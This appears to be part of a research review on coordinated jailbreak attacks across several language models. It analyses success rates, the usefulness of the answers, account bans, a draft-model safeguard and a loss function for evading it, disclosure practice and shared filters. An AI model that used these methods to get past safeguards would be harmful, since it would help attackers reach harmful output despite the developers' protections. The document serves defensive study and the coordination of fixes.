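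A search can also favor prompts that exploit the judge's errors. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' joint version of AutoDAN ranks prompts by the HarmBench classifier's verdicts, so prompts that lead to harmless answers the classifier mislabels as harmful will rank highly along with real jailbreaks. Their versions of GCG and BEAST are less prone to this because they search using the models' word probabilities and use the judge only to score the results.

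People could check Xiang and colleagues' judge by reading every answer from the AdvBench test, which is probably small enough for this. A single GCG run with about 104 requests and four models would produce around 416 answers. For larger tests, Franco's rule that four of five judge models must agree would take less work, though judge models can make the same mistakes.

### Would the answers help anyone?

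The any-model rate treats every harmful answer as equally valuable. But the model that is easiest to break may also be the least capable, in which case the attacker gets an answer that doesn't work. A better measure would give each answer a usefulness score $u_m^n$ between 0 and 1 and count only the best answer to each request:

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_m\, s_m^n u_m^n .$$

If every successful answer scored 1, $V$ would equal the any-model rate.

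Suppose a capable model breaks on 20% of requests and gives answers worth 0.9, while a weak model breaks on 90% and gives answers worth 0.2. If they fail independently, 92% of requests break at least one model, but $V$ is only 0.32. Adding a second, identical weak model that also fails independently raises the any-model rate to 99%, but $V$ rises only to 0.34.

The attacker may also have other sources of help, such as a search engine or an open model with no safeguards. If these already provide help worth $u_0$, the attack adds

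$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max\Bigl(0,\; \max_m s_m^n u_m^n - u_0\Bigr).$$

With $u_0 = 0.2$, the weak models in the example add nothing, however many of them the attacker breaks. The capable model adds 0.14. An attack that raised the capable model's break rate from 20% to 30% would increase the threat more than one that raised the weak models' break rate to 100%.

None of the main results measures usefulness. Xiang and colleagues scored toxicity, and an answer can be highly toxic but contain no workable instructions. Their score was almost the same whether GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Qwen-VL-Max chose which of the group's answers to rate (the three scores were 0.939, 0.939 and 0.938). This suggests that the choice of model had little effect on the score, but it is little evidence that the chosen answers would work.

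Biroli's tests are an even poorer measure of usefulness, because he cut off every answer after 96 tokens, which is fewer than 100 words of English. That may be long enough for a judge to tell whether the model has started to comply, but it is too short for detailed instructions.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues tested how useful jailbroken models' answers are in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). Since it is hard to grade instructions for a crime, they made models refuse ordinary questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and then jailbroke the models. The jailbroken models tended to answer less accurately than the originals. The drop in accuracy varied between attacks and reached 92% in the worst case.

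Because of this loss, an attacker may get better help from a weaker model that needs only light persuasion than from a capable model whose answer is damaged by the strong attack needed to break it. A coordinated attacker could benefit from learning which model gives the best answer to each kind of request after a jailbreak. Xiang and colleagues had a similar aim when they trained their router using people's choices of the best answers, but they judged its performance by success rate and toxicity.

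Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe a saboteur who wants to disable many companies' services. Useful instructions may not matter to this attacker, because a harmful answer sent back to the attacker doesn't make the services malfunction for other people. Their experiments show that one input can make several models give harmful answers. To show a threat to the services themselves, they would have to test whether one input could make several automated systems take a damaging action.

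### Testing against deployed services

A trained attack should work on requests it hasn't seen. Xiang and colleagues kept their test requests out of training, but drew the training and test requests from the same set. The generators may therefore have learned patterns specific to that set, such as its phrasing. Training them on AdvBench and testing them on HarmBench would show how much of the success carries over. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoid this issue by running a new search for each request, though each success then takes more work.

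Their models are also more recent. The group of eight includes OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, GLM-4.7-Flash and several versions of Qwen3. They are still small, though, and the joint versions of GCG and BEAST need gradients or token probabilities, which closed services don't normally provide.

Commercial services can also have protection outside the model. *SoK* classifies defences by whether they act before the model reads a request, while it writes an answer or after it has finished. None of the five safeguards in Xiang and colleagues' tests is a separate classifier that blocks harmful requests or finished answers. Such a filter might still stop an input that breaks the model, and a joint attack would have to get past the filters too.

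Outside testers have bypassed deployed safeguards, but their findings describe how hard individual systems are to break, so they don't show whether coordination would speed up an attack.

The International AI Safety Report's estimate for ten attempts can be used to calculate what a coordinated attack would have to beat. If ten attempts at a service have a 50% chance of at least one success, and all attempts are independent, then ten attempts at each of four services have a 94% chance, the same as 40 attempts at one service. Switching services helps only if a failure on one service predicts failure on the next attempt there more strongly than it predicts failure elsewhere.

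Account bans and query limits can change this comparison. Suppose every company bans an attacker after ten attempts. The attacker can no longer make 40 attempts at one service without opening new accounts, so using four services raises their chance of success from 50% to 94%. Criminals who can register accounts automatically may be able to keep attacking the same service, which is a reason to count accounts as well as attempts.

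Coordinated attacks differ greatly in how many attempts they need. Xiang and colleagues train their generators on open models, then send each closed model one image per request. Four services would receive only one attempt each, which makes the attack hard to stop with a query limit. But the closed models they tested are now old.

Joint AutoDAN uses only the models' text replies, so an attacker could in principle run it on closed services. With Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' settings, one joint attack on six models sends 26 prompts to each, or 156 in total. For eight models, the total is 272. If each prompt had a 10% chance of leading to a ban, the chance of an account sending all 26 without being banned would be only about 6%.

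The attacker who needs one answer can stop as soon as a service gives it, but the saboteur has to keep testing prompts on every service in the group. Bans should therefore hinder the saboteur more, unless the saboteur can develop the prompts on open models first and send only the finished ones to the services.

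## What can developers do when an attacker can choose among models?

A company that makes its own model safer stops the attacker only on requests that no other model would answer. In Xiang and colleagues' tests of four multimodal models, 93.3% of requests jailbroke at least one model, and completely fixing any one model would have lowered that rate by at most 6.6 percentage points. Companies can achieve more by working together to strengthen the weakest models and warn each other about flaws, but they have only recently begun to do so.

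### What one company's fix achieves

Mistral was the weakest of the four language models under GCG, with a success rate of 46.2%. Suppose its developer had made it resist the attack completely. If the models failed independently, the any-model rate would fall from 81.5% to

$$1 - (1-0.240)(1-0.365)(1-0.288) = 65.6\%.$$

A 46-point improvement in one model would therefore lower the group's rate by only 16 points. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because the observed rate was 75.0% and nobody has published how often the other three models failed together. After the fix, the rate would be between 36.5%, Vicuna's own rate, and an unchanged 75.0%.

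For the multimodal models, the rates that Xiang and colleagues published for each group of three show the effect of each fix directly.

| Model fixed completely | Its own rate before (%) | Group's rate afterwards (%) | Drop in group's rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 74.0 | 86.7 | 6.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6 | 87.0 | 6.3 |
| InstructBLIP | 69.2 | 87.5 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 38.5 | 90.2 | 3.1 |

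The four drops add up to 21.8 points, the share of requests that jailbroke exactly one model. Another 71.5% jailbroke two or more, and no company acting alone could have stopped the attacker on those.

Each fix reduces the overall threat more once other companies have made theirs. If the developers fixed MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL in that order, the group's rate would fall from 93.3% to 86.7%, then to 64.8%, 38.5% and zero. The last fix would lower the rate almost six times as much as the first. A company that moves early will therefore see little effect on the overall threat, even if later reductions depend on its work.

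To hold a group of $M$ equally strong, independent models to an any-model rate of $W$, each model's own rate can be no higher than

$$p = 1 - (1-W)^{1/M}.$$

To keep the share of requests on which at least one model fails at 5%, each model can fail on only 1.3% of requests if there are four models, or 0.5% if there are ten. If the models all failed on exactly the same requests, each could fail on 5%, but no company can count on that.

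Showing that a model is this safe takes more requests than the AdvBench test probably used. If an attack fails on all $N$ requests in a random sample, the true success rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/N}$ at the 95% confidence level. For 104 requests, that is 2.8%. Ruling out a rate above 1.3% takes about 230 requests with no successes, and ruling out a rate above 0.5% takes about 600. The result would hold only for the number of attempts tested.

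### The lowest part of the sea wall

Economists studied a similar problem long before language models. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, imagined an island where each resident builds a stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so building any other stretch higher than that is wasted effort. Hal Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, analysed computer systems in the same way. When a system is only as reliable as its weakest part, the person who gains least from reliability, relative to its cost, determines how reliable the system is.

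The cost of finding a jailbreak varies widely between models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (July 2026) reports that FAR.AI, a security nonprofit, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models. It sought universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts their cost above $14,200.

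An attacker who would accept any of the four models therefore pays $58. If xAI made Grok as hard to break as Claude, the price would rise only to $278, because the attacker would switch to Gemini. Anthropic and OpenAI could not raise the price by strengthening their own models.

The claim in FAR.AI's announcement that Claude and GPT "did not fail once" covers only universal jailbreaks, so narrower attacks may still have worked. Franco's tree search, which attacked one request at a time, succeeded on 5.0% of requests against Fable 5.

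The weakest model determines an attacker's overall success rate less than it determines the attacker's costs, because it resists some requests that succeed against other models. In the multimodal tests, fixing any one model would have lowered the overall success rate a little.

A company with a strong model may reduce the threat more by helping a weaker competitor than by improving its own model further. It could share a filter or support a minimum standard for all models. FAR.AI published a first version of such a standard with its leaderboard, listing public attacks that some developers already withstand. The theory also leaves out private motives. A company with a weak model may want to fix it because of lawsuits, regulators or bad publicity, whatever the effect on the group.

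### When the other models are less capable

A fix can matter a great deal even if it hardly changes the any-model rate. In the earlier example, a capable model breaks on 20% of requests and gives answers worth 0.9, while a weak model breaks on 90% and gives answers worth 0.2.

| | Any-model rate (%) | Average value of the best answer | Gain over help worth 0.2 from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fixed | 92 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
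| Weak model fixed | 20 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Capable model fixed | 90 | 0.18 | 0 |

Fixing the capable model barely lowers the any-model rate, but the two fixes reduce the value of the answers equally. If the attacker can already get help worth 0.2 elsewhere, only fixing the capable model makes a difference. The companies with the most capable models therefore have the strongest reason to act alone.

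The attacker's alternative may be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without safeguards. No company can recall or patch the downloaded copies. For any task that such a model does well, jailbreaking commercial services adds little to what an attacker can already do.

This argument played a part in a dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Amazon found that it could get the model to look for security holes by presenting the task as repairing code. The US government responded with export restrictions, and the model was unavailable for three weeks. But in Anthropic's own tests, less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same holes, so a perfect safeguard on Fable 5 would not have stopped an attacker from finding them. Anthropic tested a handful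 of models and had an obvious interest in the result.

What attackers can do with existing tools also grows over time. IT Brief New Zealand reports Anthropic's view that finding one particular flaw would have been a major gain for an attacker before its public disclosure, but would be no gain now because scanners and existing models can find it too.

### Defences that nobody has tested yet

Xiang and colleagues suggest several defences against an attacker who can choose among models. They tested none of them, because their experiments covered only existing safeguards.

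They first suggest that each company drive the attack success rate on its model close to zero, since a rate that looks acceptable for one model may not be acceptable for a group. The arithmetic supports this, because four models would each need a rate of 1.3% to keep the group rate at 5%. But the lowest rate that any tested safeguard achieved on a single model was 3.8%, about three times as high, for LLaVA-1.5 with IMMUNE. That result also came from a separate attack, not a coordinated one.

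They also suggest that a company run their joint attack, note which requests its model is most vulnerable to, and train a small filter to reject similar ones. This would require few resources, and the filter could be updated without retraining the model. But joint training may be a poor way to find those requests, because it steers each generator towards the requests it handles better than the other generators do. A company could therefore miss a weakness because a competitor's model was even weaker on the same requests. Once the competitor fixed its model, attackers would have a reason to exploit that weakness. A separate attack on the company's own model would give a fuller list of requests to filter.

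The third idea is adversarial training. The company would use specialised generators to produce attacks, train its model to refuse them, and then train new generators against the improved model. Repeating the cycle is important because defences that resist a fixed set of attacks often fail against an attack designed to beat them. Adversarial training has the same gap in coverage as the filter. Both methods could also make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so a test would have to measure these mistaken refusals as well as how often attacks succeed.

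A company would need to test any of these defences against an attacker who adapts to it. If a filter stops Mistral from answering requests about malware, the attacker can retrain another model's generator to handle those requests. A fair test would add the defence to one model, rerun the joint attack on the whole group, and measure how far the any-model rate falls.

### Using transfer to catch jailbreaks

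Defenders can use transfer too. If a jailbreak made for a large model also works on a tiny one, a company can run each prompt on the tiny model first and check its output. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard on this principle in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*.

A "draft" model, with only 125 or 135 million parameters, writes $b$ short-lived answers that the user never sees. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, reads the prompt together with each draft and labels it unsafe ($\ell_i = 1$) or safe ($\ell_i = 0$). The system refuses the prompt if

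$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \ell_i > \tau$$

and otherwise passes it to the large model. The main tests used 20 drafts and a threshold of 0.15, so four unsafe drafts were enough to block a prompt.

Even if the jailbreak only sometimes works on the draft model, a few unsafe drafts are a warning sign, because the small models almost never wrote anything unsafe when given ordinary prompts.

Cai and colleagues protected three models, Llama 3 (70B), Qwen 1.5 (72B) and Phi-3 Medium, and attacked them with GCG and AutoDAN. They compared the safeguard with two ordinary uses of Llama Guard 2. The first checks only the prompt, which is fast but gives the classifier little evidence. The second waits for the large model's full answer, which gives the classifier more evidence, but by then the company has already used the computing power to generate it.

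| | Compared with reading only the prompt | Compared with reading the full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average reduction in missed attacks | 32.4% | 17.4% |
| Standard deviation | 32.9 | 44.7 |

The reductions varied widely around their averages. Compared with the prompt-only guard, the safeguard missed 57% fewer GCG attacks but less than 8% fewer AutoDAN attacks. In the second column, the safeguard must have missed more attacks than the guard that read the full answer in at least one case, because six reductions averaging 17.4% couldn't otherwise be so spread out.

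The safeguard detected attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for the full answer took up to 334 seconds. It also let through 98% of harmless prompts, the same as the prompt-only guard. However, in the paper's own analysis of different thresholds, it let through 95% at a threshold of 0.20 and fewer at lower thresholds. That is hard to reconcile with 98% at 0.15, so the safeguard may block more harmless prompts than the main result suggests.

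Its main weakness is that it catches only attacks that transfer. GCG prompts worked on some of the small models up to 88% of the time, while most of the rates for AutoDAN were below 20%. An attacker could also aim for an input that doesn't transfer, by minimising

$$-\log p_{\text{target}} + \lambda \log p_{\text{draft}},$$

where the two probabilities are the chances that the large model and the draft model begin the harmful answer, and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection. This is a coordinated attack with one sign reversed, since the attacker wants one model to comply and the other not to.

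Cai and colleagues describe this attack but didn't run it. They argue that it would be difficult because the two models divide text into different tokens. That difference is not a strong defence, because Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' joint version of GCG already avoids the problem by passing suffixes between models as text. Keeping the choice of draft model secret would probably help more.

A tiny model may also be too limited to react to some attacks. If a request is in a cipher that only the large model can decode, the tiny model's drafts are likely to be harmless nonsense, and the prompt would go through.

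### Warning other companies

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to tell each company. The CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that handles reports of software flaws, dealt with such a case in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). One jailbreak affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the other affected seven. Each used almost the same wording across services. Three months earlier, the centre's notice *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) had covered only one company's model.

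The centre notified five companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April. The first five had 50 days to respond and X had 17. Microsoft's Copilot is on the list of affected services, but the record includes no date for the centre's notice to Microsoft.

The record also contains little about what the companies did. According to the notice, various vendors made statements and changed their services, but it includes only DeepSeek's statement, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in its system's architecture. The notice lists the status of the other six companies as "unknown". To find out whether the group had become safer, a researcher would have had to retest every service.

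*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more organised process in which researchers would report flaws in a standard form, companies would give researchers legal protection, and a coordinating body would pass each report to every developer it might concern. The public database AVID already distinguishes a report, which describes a single occurrence, from a vulnerability, which describes a failure that recurs. A jailbreak that works on eight services would produce many reports but might be only one vulnerability.

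Developers have also begun to share information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. Such an agreement can shorten the time between one company's discovery of a vulnerability and another's fix, but outsiders can't easily tell how much the members share or how quickly they act on it.

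The companies also need a common way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic argued that a shared standard would help developers decide which findings to deal with first, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Quartz (2026) reported that the draft scored a jailbreak on how much capability it gives the attacker, how broad that gain is, how easy the jailbreak is to use and how easy it is to discover.

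The Frontier Model Forum has since released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework with four very similar scores, each from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. The framework covers safeguards against cyberattacks, as Kumari notes in *Explained*, so it doesn't yet help with jailbreaks in other areas.

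The most important score is capability gain, which is zero if the attacker could do the same thing with existing models or tools. This is sensible for one company deciding what to fix, but it could mislead a group of companies. Suppose the same jailbreak gets equally useful help from two companies' models, and nothing else offers as much. If each company counts the other's model as an existing alternative, both will score the jailbreak zero and neither will treat it as urgent, even though the attacker would lose that help if both fixed it. The companies could instead measure the gain against what an attacker would have left after every affected company had fixed the jailbreak.

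Companies can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests, including jailbreaks, on the other's public models and published the results. But this was a pilot, and Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still takes place inside the company that built the model.

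### What cooperation can cost

Sharing a working jailbreak makes it more likely to leak. If eight companies each have an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 15%. A leak would do the most damage to the company slowest to fix its model. Companies can reduce the risk by first sharing a general description, then giving the exact wording only to those whose models are affected.

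Competition law can also make companies cautious about working with rivals. An agreement on prices or release dates could restrict competition, and an agreement on which requests to refuse might raise similar questions, because it affects what customers can buy. Sharing technical details of an attack is easier to justify. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That statement is reassuring, but it long predates jailbreaks of language models and doesn't settle whether the same reasoning applies to them.

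A less obvious drawback of using the same safety filter everywhere is that it misses the same requests everywhere. Suppose each of four companies puts a filter in front of its model. Each filter misses 10% of harmful requests, and each model breaks, independently of the others, on 30% of the requests that reach it. The table compares four filters that fail independently with one filter that all the companies share.

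| | At least one model breaks (%) | All four break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent filters | 11.5 | 0.00008 |
| One shared filter | 7.6 | 0.08 |

The shared filter is better against an attacker who needs only one answer, because the attacker can't get a request past one company's filter after another's has blocked it. But it makes all four models a thousand times more likely to fail together. The same trade-off applies to variety among the models themselves.

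The shared filter's advantage is also fragile. Attackers would have only one filter to study, and a way past it would work against four times as many models. If their extra effort raised its miss rate from 10% to just over 15%, the shared filter would be worse on both measures. Companies might do better to share training examples but build their filters separately.

### What a group-level test would report

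Most published tests give only a success rate for each model, but the testers usually have the data to report which requests broke which models. The next table shows what such a group-level report could contain, with the figures available for Xiang and colleagues' four multimodal models under separate attacks on AdvBench.

| Measure | Result for the four multimodal models |
|---|---|
| Requests that break at least one model | 93.3% |
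| Requests that break exactly one model | 21.8% |
| Requests that break all four | 30.7% |
| Largest effect of fixing one model | 6.6 points, for MiniGPT-4 |
| Success with the same number of attempts on one model | Not measured |
| Fewest shared inputs that break the whole group | Not measured |
| Usefulness of the best answer | Not measured |
| Help available from open-weight models without a jailbreak | Not measured |

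The effect of fixing each model should appear next to the rate at which attacks on that model succeed. Otherwise, a company with a weak model could look harmless just because its competitors' models fail on the same requests.

An independent organisation would be better placed to run such a test than any of the companies, which may not want to give competitors detailed access. It could publish the totals and keep the jailbreaks private. FAR.AI's leaderboard already does part of this by testing four companies' models in the same way. Testing the models as a group would also measure how many of the 448 universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found for Grok worked on Gemini.

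Companies update their models often, so the testers would need to keep the results for every request. When one model changes, the testers could rerun the separate attacks on that model alone and recalculate the group's rate. Coordinated attacks would take more work to retest, because a change to one model can alter what the attacker does with the others.
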